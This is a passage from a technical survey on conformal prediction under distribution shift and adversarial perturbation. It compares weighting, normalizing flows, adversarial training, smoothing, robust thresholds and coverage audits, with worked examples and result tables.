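On the Seattle traffic data, weighting alone gave worse coverage than ordinary conformal prediction. Xu and colleagues explain that covariate shift and concept shift can partly cancel each other. Suppose a threshold of 10 km/h gives 90% coverage on the calibration roads. On a new road, lighter traffic alone would lower the required threshold to 6 km/h, but drivers there react differently to congestion, which raises it back to 10. The ordinary threshold is correct by luck, while weighting accounts only for the lighter traffic and lowers the threshold to 6.

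The density estimates are another weak point. WR-CP's coverage varied more on the airfoil data, which have five input variables and only 500 calibration examples, than on the other datasets.

### When the test data are not a mixture

For mixtures of the sources, Xu and colleagues prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − g,

where g is the largest coverage gap of any single source at the threshold in use. They compared WR-CP at α = 0.1 with worst-case sets calibrated to the same guaranteed coverage. WR-CP's sets were 26.9% smaller on average. They were smaller on four datasets, about the same size on the Seattle data and larger on the airfoil data.

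Neither method's guarantee extends beyond mixtures. If a fourth town has prices around £300,000, the model that predicts £230,000 is wrong by at least £60,000 there. Its errors in the other towns never exceed £40,000, so coverage in the fourth town is zero at any target that gives a finite threshold. The worst-case method fails there too, because its threshold is at most £50,000 for the model that predicts £220,000. Using data from past years has the same weakness whenever prices move outside their old range.

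### Moving new examples back to the calibration distribution

Even when average coverage is equal across sources, it can be poor for some inputs within a source. *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* aims for coverage at each input without changing the prediction model. It trains a second network to transform examples from the sources so that they look like calibration examples. This network is a normalizing flow, meaning it is made of invertible steps.

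The flow has two branches, one for inputs and one for answers, because the answer to a new input is unknown. Prediction takes three steps:

1. Transform the new input with the first branch.
2. Compute a prediction interval for the transformed input with conformalized quantile regression. This method predicts a lower and an upper limit for each input and then uses calibration scores to correct them, so the width can vary between inputs.
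3. Include every answer that the second branch transforms into a value inside that interval.

For example, if every price has risen by £30,000, the second branch can learn to subtract £30,000. An interval from £180,000 to £220,000 at old prices then becomes £210,000 to £250,000. The flow needs labelled examples of the higher prices to learn this.

An invertible function of a single number must either always rise or always fall, which is too restrictive for many shifts. The second branch therefore takes a random number as an extra input, so the same example can get different prediction sets unless the user fixes the random seed. The method finds the set by testing 1,000 candidate answers, which adds about 0.03 seconds per prediction.

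The experiments used nine datasets on proteins, bicycle rentals, traffic, influenza and hospital stays, with three sources in each task. They measured failure as the largest deviation from target coverage in any slice of the inputs that held at least 10% of the test examples. At a 90% target, the flow had the lowest deviation, ahead of WR-CP, weighting, the worst-case method and quantile regression without the flow. Its results were close to those of quantile regression on unshifted data, which also misses the target in some slices. On the protein data, performance changed little between 2 and 12 sources but became clearly worse with fewer than 750 examples per source.

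The prediction sets were large on the traffic, influenza and hospital data. If two hospitals have similar patients but very different lengths of stay, the hospital can't be identified from the input, so the set has to allow for both. A variant that also uses the source gave much smaller sets. A hospital would normally have this information, but a forecaster facing an unfamiliar mixture might not.

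The theory behind the method gives a weaker guarantee than its results might suggest. When the score is the absolute residual, the coverage gap at each input, averaged over test inputs, is at most

√(2M) · (c·W + ¼),

where W is the W₁ distance between the joint distributions of inputs and answers, and c depends on how much of the shift is concept shift. With M = 1, this bound is 0.35 even if the flow removes the shift completely. The ¼ comes from replacing √W with the larger quantity W + ¼. Averaging the square roots directly gives √(2M·c·W), which does fall to zero. However, c can be infinite, for example when the best pairing of old and new examples moves every input.

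### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training is the usual training method for small worst-case perturbations. At each step, it searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the altered images. This makes the network less sensitive near the training data, again without fixing k.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, tested networks trained without this penalty. They attacked both the calibration and the test images, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Coverage held because the calibration and test images were still exchangeable, but the prediction sets contained almost every label. On unaltered images, the same networks' prediction sets averaged 1.03 labels on CIFAR-10 and 2.39 on CIFAR-100.

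Adversarial training made the sets informative again. The next table gives the average set size for a 90% coverage target under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training designed to improve accuracy under attack. The methods in the last two rows add a weighting scheme by Liu and colleagues.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Birds (200 species) |
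|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2.54 | 14.29 | 23.73 | 17.75 |
| TRADES | 2.49 | 12.22 | 22.82 | 22.29 |
| MART | 3.07 | 15.26 | 28.89 | 25.01 |
| Adversarial training, weighted | 2.50 | 11.61 | 18.54 | 16.56 |
| TRADES, weighted | 2.44 | 10.76 | 17.02 | 18.19 |

Higher accuracy under attack doesn't always give smaller prediction sets. On CIFAR-100, MART raised accuracy under attack from 24.9% to 27.4% but also enlarged the sets. Accuracy measures only how often the network ranks the true label first, but set size also depends on how low the true label ranks when the network is wrong.

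The weighting scheme therefore gives more weight to training images whose true label ranks near the top but not first. Images that the network already classifies correctly need less weight, and training may not help with those whose true label ranks very low. A scheme that concentrated on the hardest images made the sets larger. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty on the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many labels. This reduced the average CIFAR-100 set from 14.29 to 13.29 labels.

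*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also reports smaller sets after adversarial training, but attributes them to higher entropy. Both explanations can be right. Under attack, an ordinary network may put nearly all its probability on a wrong label, so the threshold must be very loose to include the true one. Spreading the probability more evenly shrinks the sets at first, but spreading it further enlarges them by making more wrong labels plausible.

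The attack used for calibration matters as much as the training. The same work relates the strength of this attack to coverage on test images, and gives conditions under which coverage stays within a chosen tolerance when the calibration and test attacks differ in strength. Its experiments confirmed that coverage changes monotonically with attack strength. A user can therefore calibrate for a range of strengths, but still has to anticipate the kind of attack.

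An attack that lowers accuracy may not enlarge the prediction sets the most. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network produced 14.3 labels per set under AutoAttack but 23.8 under a simpler attack with 100 steps. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) therefore designed an attack on set size itself. The attack maximises a smoothed count of the labels whose raw outputs exceed the true label's, and it requires neither α nor q. Their training method uses one part of the training data to set a threshold and another to reduce set size on attacked images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet, the attack produced larger sets than existing attacks did, and training against it also improved robustness to the existing attacks.

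### Why a low penalty proves little

The penalty depends only on the network's scores on the training data, so a low penalty does not certify robustness to every permitted change. Suppose a score is 0.5 at every training input, but between two of them it rises by 0.4 and falls back within a distance of 0.01. The penalty is zero because all the sources have identical scores, yet k is at least 80. Moving an input by only 0.005 can make its score cross a threshold of 0.8.

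Adversarial training includes a search between the training inputs, but a better search may find a more harmful change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method's coverage depends on knowing the attack in advance.

Even for shifts that the data represent, the square-root bound is loose when the distance between the score distributions is small. The distance on the training examples is also likely to be too low, because training adjusted the network to reduce it on those examples. Xu and colleagues derive a correction for sampling error, but it contains constants the user doesn't know.

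WR-CP and the branched flow both use the calibration examples in training and again to set the final prediction sets. The usual coverage guarantee requires that calibration data play no part in training, so it doesn't apply here even without a shift. In experiments, strictly splitting the data made no noticeable difference to the flow's coverage. Fresh calibration examples restore the guarantee for unshifted data but don't protect against a new shift.

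### Training for a certified procedure

A network trained in any of these ways can still have a certificate if a separate step provides it. Randomized smoothing does this, because its constant of 1/σ holds for every network. Training then affects only the size of the sets. Yan and colleagues use this in robust conformal training, which imitates the whole smoothed procedure during training:

1. Split each batch of training images into a calibration part and a prediction part.
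2. Average each score over eight noisy copies of the image and apply Φ⁻¹.
3. Compute a threshold from the calibration part and raise it by ε/σ. A smooth approximation to sorting lets gradients pass through this step.
4. Replace "in the set" or "not in the set" with a number between 0 and 1 for each label in the prediction part.
5. Penalise sets that leave out the true label and sets that contain more than one label.

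They retrained only the last layer of each network. The table shows average certified set sizes for a 90% target, ε = 0.125 and 256 noisy copies per image at prediction time. All results use the score transformation described earlier. A label's cumulative score is the total probability the network assigns to all more likely labels, plus a random share of the label's own probability.

| Data and score | Without robust training | With robust training |
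|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 − p | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| CIFAR-10, cumulative | 2.69 | 2.82 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 − p | 26.06 | 18.30 |
| CIFAR-100, cumulative | 21.96 | 20.01 |

The largest gain, on CIFAR-100 with the score 1 − p, is less impressive than it looks. Without robust training, the set size had a standard deviation of 15.5 over 50 random splits, because some splits gave sets that contained every label. Using 512 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced the average set size to 13.60 labels without retraining.

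Training must imitate the smoothing, however. Yan and colleagues also tried ordinary conformal training, which aims to reduce set size but doesn't account for noise or the raised threshold. On CIFAR-10, with the score 1 − p and the older, uncertified smoothing method, ordinary training increased the average set size from 2.11 labels to 3.50, while robust conformal training reduced it to 1.93. Robust training took about 95 minutes, compared with 50 for ordinary training, because it runs the network on several noisy copies of every image.

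## Widening the prediction sets and auditing them

Someone who knows k and can bound the size of a shift can raise the threshold until coverage stays at 1−α under every permitted shift, which gives a robust prediction set. Alternatively, they can keep the ordinary threshold and certify how far coverage could fall.

### The robust threshold

Coverage after a shift of size (ε, ρ) is at least F_P(q − kε) − ρ. Aolaritei and colleagues find the robust threshold by choosing q so that this bound equals 1−α:

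1. Sort the n calibration scores.
2. Take the score with rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α+ρ)⌉ + 1. This raises the quantile level from 1−α to 1−α+ρ.
3. Add kε to that score.
4. Admit every answer that scores no higher than the result.

With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.02, the product in step 2 is 1,001 × 0.92 = 920.92, which rounds up to 921, so the rank is 922. The robust threshold is the 922nd smallest score plus kε, whereas the ordinary threshold is the 901st smallest score.

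We can check the guarantee by subtracting kε from the robust threshold, which leaves the 922nd score. On average over calibration sets, at least 922/1,001 of the scores under P are at or below that score, so coverage after the shift is at least 0.921 − 0.02 = 0.901. The 921st score would also be enough, because 921/1,001 − 0.02 is just above 0.9.

Robust sets cover too much when the shift is milder than the worst case. For example, if the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, with k = 1 and ε = 0.05, the robust threshold is about 0.97, so without any shift the sets contain the true answer about 97% of the time.

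The effect of adding kε depends on the score function. Suppose the 922nd score belongs to a label with probability 0.05. With −log p, adding 0.5 divides the probability cutoff by e^0.5, which lowers it to about 0.03. With 1 − p, adding 0.05 lowers the cutoff to zero, so every set contains every label.

### Why ρ must stay below α

A shift of size ρ can push the scores of a fraction ρ of the examples above any finite threshold. If ρ is greater than α, the miss rate the user permits, the sets then miss too many answers. If ρ equals α, the sets can't miss any of the other examples, so the threshold has to be at least the highest score those examples can have. A finite calibration set isn't enough to determine that score.

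The threshold widens the prediction sets considerably well before ρ reaches α. The table uses 1,000 calibration examples, α = 0.1 and the accurate classifier from the section on bounds, which has 80% of its scores between 0 and 0.1 and the rest spread evenly up to 1.

| ρ | Rank of the score | Typical score at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 902 | 0.55 |
| 0.02 | 922 | 0.64 |
| 0.05 | 952 | 0.78 |
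| 0.09 | 992 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | none | infinite |

At ρ = 0.09, only eight calibration scores are higher than the chosen one, and a kε of 0.05 would raise the threshold above 1. A user who expects 5% of labels to be wrong therefore can't have a useful 95% guarantee, and even a 90% guarantee makes the sets noticeably larger.

### Limiting the likelihood ratio

In 2024, Cauchois and colleagues published a way to build robust prediction sets when the shift is measured by an f-divergence. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) over P, where w is the likelihood ratio of Q to P and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The χ² divergence, for example, uses f(w) = (w − 1)².

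These sets need only a higher quantile level, with nothing added to the score. If the sets cover a fraction c of the examples from P, a shift with a χ² divergence of at most r can lower coverage to

c − √( r·c(1−c) ),

and no lower. The most damaging shift multiplies the probability of all the covered examples by one factor and that of all the missed examples by another, and the formula follows from setting the divergence of that shift to r. The user then raises c until the result is 1−α.

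Suppose the proportion of old patients doubles from 10% to 20%. The likelihood ratios are 2 for old patients and 0.89 for young ones, and the χ² divergence is 0.11. Sets that cover 96.3% of the original patients keep at least 90% coverage under any shift with a χ² divergence of at most 0.11. The total variation distance of the same shift is 0.10, so describing it by ρ alone would require ρ = α and an infinite threshold. The χ² limit gives a finite threshold because moving a tenth of the probability onto a few very high scores would make the squared ratio too large to satisfy the limit.

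A χ² limit on the inputs, like likelihood-ratio weighting, is useless when every photograph is foggy, because P and Q barely overlap. The divergence between the two score distributions may be finite, but estimating it requires labels from Q. The calculation also has a simple formula only for some choices of f. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Environments Shift* that it generally requires solving a convex optimisation problem.

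### Allowing for an unlucky calibration set

The guarantee for the 922nd score holds on average over calibration sets, so the one set a user has may give less. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares two ways to correct for this. (Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision with the best worst-case result over all distributions near the observed data.)

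The conformal correction raises the quantile level again. The simplest version adds √(ln(10)/(2n)) to the level, or 0.034 when n = 1,000, to reach the target for at least 90% of calibration sets. The running example then uses the 955th score plus kε. An exact binomial calculation lowers the 955th score to about the 932nd with the same confidence.

The other correction leaves the level at 1−α+ρ and adds a second margin to the score, in addition to kε. This margin must be at least the W∞ distance between the true score distribution and the calibration scores. A proven margin is √(ln(20)/(2n)) divided by the lowest density of the scores over their range. For the accurate classifier above, whose lowest density is 0.22, this is 0.17. With a 75% target and no shift, the conformal correction raises that classifier's threshold by only about 0.004, because the scores near the threshold are dense.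 The added margin is about 40 times as large because it depends on the density where scores are sparsest, even if the threshold is elsewhere.

The lowest density is usually unknown, so in practice people tune the margin and lose the guarantee. The same work tested a margin of 0.03 on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with the score 1 − p and no shift. In 6% of trials, the margin raised the threshold above 1, so every set contained all 1,000 classes. The average set size was 3.0 labels over the other trials and 63.1 over all of them. The exact binomial correction gave sets averaging 2.0 labels and reached 90% coverage in 90% of trials, as intended.

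The next table shows the results under mild motion blur, with a score shift of 0.002 and ρ = 0.02.

| Correction for the calibration set | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median set size | Trials with every label in every set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 2.5 | not given |
| Higher level (0.034) | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
| Margin of 0.02 added to the score | not given | 10.7 | 34% |

The higher level is therefore the better default. The added margin's one advantage is that it gives a finite threshold even with very few calibration examples, when the conformal correction would include every answer. This matters most for scores without an upper limit, such as the error in a predicted path.

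### Tests with noise and wrong labels

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their robust threshold on MNIST and ImageNet with a 90% target and the score −log p. They calibrated on clean images, then added random noise of up to u to every pixel value in the test images, with u measured in standard deviations of the pixel values. They also replaced a fraction of the test labels with neighbouring ones. They used three combinations, from u = 0.25 with 1% wrong labels to u = 1 with 5%.

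Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the shift grew. The robust threshold and the χ² sets both kept coverage at 90% or more in every case. The two methods gave sets of similar size on ImageNet, but the χ² sets were much larger on MNIST. Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the χ² radius separately for each combination and found that coverage was very sensitive to it. For their own method, they set ρ to the fraction of wrong labels and kε to 2u throughout.

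The factor k = 2 was set by hand because the network's global Lipschitz constant made the bound too loose. This replaces a proven limit with the assumption that, apart from the fraction ρ, noise of size u raises −log p by at most 2u, where p is the true label's probability. At u = 1, this means the noise divides that probability by at most e², or about 7.4.

The random noise was mild enough for coverage to hold, but a deliberate change of the same size may not be. An attacker who can move every pixel by a full standard deviation might well cut the true label's probability from 0.9 to one in a million, which raises −log p by 13.7. The guarantee for every shift within (ε, ρ) is therefore lost, and the tests show good coverage for only one kind of noise. Aolaritei and colleagues kept k = 2 because it gave valid coverage in these tests, so the same tests can't confirm it independently. For a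 known kind of noise, a high quantile of the measured rises in score, as in the section on finding k, would give a valid guarantee without k.

They also used iWildCam, where the shift comes from new camera positions and dates. Nobody knows ε or ρ for such a shift, so they tried a grid of pairs, with score shifts from 0 to 2 and ρ from 0 to 0.02, and plotted each pair's coverage on the test photographs. The pairs that gave exactly 90% coverage produced prediction sets containing about 7 of the 182 classes.

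A list of seven candidate species is useful to a biologist sorting photographs, but we learn little about the method from this test, because finding those pairs required labels from the new cameras. All the pairs give nearly the same threshold, since coverage on a given set of test images depends only on the threshold. Recalibrating on the labelled photographs would have found that threshold directly. The result does show that some small pair (ε, ρ) can account for a natural shift, but it doesn't show how to find the pair in advance.

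### Robust sets from a 1-Lipschitz network

Massena and colleagues avoid guessing k by using a 1-Lipschitz network. Their method, lip-rcp, runs the network once on each new image and lowers every label's score by the largest amount that a perturbation of size ε could have raised it. Lowering the new scores by kε gives the same sets as raising the threshold by kε. lip-rcp handles the case ρ = 0.

With the sigmoid score, a tighter version works directly on the raw outputs. For example, if the ordinary set includes labels with a raw output of at least 2, the robust set includes those with at least 2 − ε. The score's temperature and offset then have no effect on the sets, and the threshold can't exceed the top of the score's range.

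A softmax score gives larger robust sets than a sigmoid score because it depends on every raw output. Its bound assumes that the perturbation raises one output by ε and lowers all the others by ε at the same time, which may be impossible. On a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, robust sets averaged 2.38 labels with the softmax score and 1.72 with the sigmoid score.

The table compares lip-rcp with CAS, the smoothing method that uses the whole distribution of noisy scores. CAS used 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and the target coverage was 90%. The times are per image for ImageNet and per run for CIFAR-10.

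| Test | Method | Set size | Coverage on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ε = 0.02 | lip-rcp | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.02 | CAS | 1,000 | 100% | 7.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | lip-rcp | 1.89 | 92.8% | 10 s |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 | CAS | 2.30 | 94.6% | 2,615 s |

The CIFAR-10 comparison is fairer because both methods used the same 1-Lipschitz network. On ImageNet, CAS used an ordinary ResNet50 that had not learned to classify noisy images, and only 500 images in total because of its computing time. With 500 images, lip-rcp averaged 118.5 labels, so the sample size explains little of the difference. Massena and colleagues also left the noise level of CAS at twice ε in both tests, and acknowledge that tuning it could shrink its sets. Lip-rcp is clearly faster, but its advantage in set size could narrow.

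A set of 111 labels excludes 889 classes with a guarantee, but few people could use it as an answer. Ordinary sets from a ResNet-152 average 1.8 labels on clean photographs. ImageNet has about 120 breeds of dog, so a set of 111 labels could at best mean "some kind of dog", and its labels aren't guaranteed to be related. Such sets could help rule things out, for example to confirm that a photograph doesn't show a particular dangerous object.

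The guarantee also covers only very small perturbations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, rounding a 224 by 224 pixel photograph to the usual 256 brightness levels moves it by about 0.44 in Euclidean distance, which is 22 times the guarantee's limit of ε = 0.02. The ImageNet result is best read as proof that certified sets can be computed at this scale, but it is not yet a usable defence. Making the sets smaller will mainly require more accurate 1-Lipschitz networks.

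A known k also limits how far tampering can lower the threshold. If someone alters b calibration images by up to ε each to lower their scores, the threshold falls by at most kε and by at most b ranks. Massena and colleagues compute the largest possible fall and correct for it. With 4,750 calibration images and ε = 0.25, the average CIFAR-10 prediction set had 2.07 labels when the correction allowed for 6 altered images and 2.19 when it allowed for 50. The correction doesn't cover altered labels, since a new label can change the score abruptly.

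### Keeping the ordinary sets and certifying their coverage

Users who need small sets may prefer to keep the ordinary threshold and learn how much coverage an attack could cost. Massena and colleagues provide an audit for this:

1. Compute q from the calibration set as usual.
2. Take m further labelled examples from P that played no part in training or calibration.
3. For each ε, count the share of them whose true answer scores at most q − kε. These answers stay in their sets after any perturbation of up to ε.
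4. Reduce each share to allow for sampling error, using an exact binomial limit.

The result is a curve of guaranteed coverage against ε. With probability at least 1−δ, the guarantee holds simultaneously for every ε and every method of attack, so the user can decide which ε matters after seeing the curve.

Checking m−1 points on the curve is enough because worst-case coverage can only fall as ε grows. The points can be chosen so that coverage falls by at most 1/m between neighboring ones. If all the checks hold, the curve between them is off by at most 1/m. Each check allows a failure probability of δ/(2m−2) for the upper and lower limits together. The main theorem omits the 1/m term that appears in the proofs, but with m = 5,000 this term is only 0.02 percentage points.

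Certifying every ε lowers the certified coverage only slightly. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, m was 5,000 and δ was 0.0001. If 80% of the examples pass at some ε, the certified coverage there is about 76.7%, compared with about 77.8% for a single ε fixed in advance.

On CIFAR-10, the 1-Lipschitz network had higher certified coverage than an ordinary network checked with the verifier CROWN. This comparison is between complete systems because the networks themselves differed. On the larger datasets, Massena and colleagues could compute the curve only for 1-Lipschitz networks.

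Using separate examples in step 2 corrects an error in earlier work. When Gendler and colleagues introduced smoothed scores, they also stated a theorem on the coverage of ordinary sets under attack. The theorem's lower limit on coverage is computed from the same calibration scores as the threshold, so it varies with the calibration set, but the proof relies on a lemma that holds only for a limit fixed in advance. Massena and colleagues found the same mistake in part of a proposition in the paper that introduced CAS.

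For example, with 999 uniformly distributed calibration scores, a 90% target and kε = 0.1, average coverage under the worst attack is 80%. The share of calibration scores at or below q − 0.1 also averages 80%, but it has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Reporting that share as a guaranteed minimum would therefore overstate average coverage for about half of all calibration sets. The error is small here and grows as the calibration set shrinks. It doesn't affect the robust sets in either paper, which rely on other proofs.

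### Choosing ε and ρ

The best source for ε and ρ is knowledge of what causes the shift. For example, a camera's specification gives a limit on its sensor noise, and checking old records shows how many labels are wrong. ε must use the same measure of distance as k, which for lip-rcp is always Euclidean distance.

Past shifts are the next best source. A hospital group with labelled data from several sites can calibrate on one site, compute the scores of the true answers at another, and compare the two sorted lists. For each ρ, it finds the smallest rise in score, h, for which F_P(t − h) − ρ is no higher than the other site's curve at every t. Because h replaces kε, the group doesn't need to know k. The largest h over all pairs of sites is a reasonable allowance for a new site only if the new site differs from the old ones no more than they differed from each other.

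Several pairs of ε and ρ usually describe the same shift, and the user can pick the pair with the lowest threshold. A small increase in ρ raises the threshold by that increase divided by the density of the scores near the threshold. For the accurate classifier, that density is 0.22, so each percentage point of ρ adds 0.045. Accounting for the most sensitive 1% of inputs with ρ instead of ε therefore lowers the threshold if it reduces kε by more than 0.045. In the earlier example, where one input in a hundred was far more sensitive than the rest, covering every input with kε gives a threshold of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which admits every answer. Setting ρ = 0.01 and kε = 0.01 gives 0.92.

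Reducing the shift is better than allowing for a large one. Rahaman and colleagues did this for a simulated car that has to avoid two others. The other cars' movement depends on their average sideways speed, which the car can observe. They trained a generative model to produce calibration scores for any given speed, so they needed a margin only for the difference between the generated scores and the real ones. They estimated that difference from a few real trajectories, or from a formula for the model's error. With either margin, coverage met its 90% target in all ten test environments, five of which the model had not seen in training. Generated scores without a margin still led to collisions when the car planned its whole route at the start.

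An estimate from a few trajectories is uncertain, so it doesn't carry the full guarantee. Anyone with a few hundred labelled examples from Q should recalibrate on them directly, which doesn't require ε or ρ. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that when no data are available, users can treat the size of the shift as a tuning parameter, much as engineers use safety margins in control systems. This is sensible, but users should then report that they chose the margin and that the coverage is conditional on it.

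### Signs of a wrong choice

Before deployment, the user can check whether the assumed shift is too large by computing the robust sets for clean inputs and counting how many contain every possible answer. If many do, or if coverage on clean labelled data is 99% when the target is 90%, the sets allow for far more shift than they can handle while remaining useful. The user can then assume a smaller shift, raise α or use a smoother model.

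Values that are too small are more dangerous, and labelled examples from Q are the surest way to detect them. The robust threshold of 0.97 in the first example gives 97% coverage without a shift and about 90% under the worst permitted one. Measured coverage of 92% would still meet the target, but the shift would have used up most of the margin. Coverage clearly below 90% would mean that the shift is larger than (ε, ρ) or that k is too low. In the ImageNet-C tests in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, with ε and ρ fixed at their values for the mildest severity, the most reliable method with usable sets met its guarantee for all three types of corruption only up to severity 2 of 5.

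Unlabelled inputs allow a partial check of the assumed values. An input's lowest score across all labels also changes by at most k per unit of distance, so its distribution must obey the same bound as the scores of the true answers. For example, if 95% of calibration inputs have a lowest score of at most 0.30, with kε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, then at least 93% of the new inputs must have a lowest score of at most 0.35. If only 80% of a large sample do, the assumed values are wrong. Passing the check proves much less, because a change in the true answers alone doesn't affect the lowest scores.
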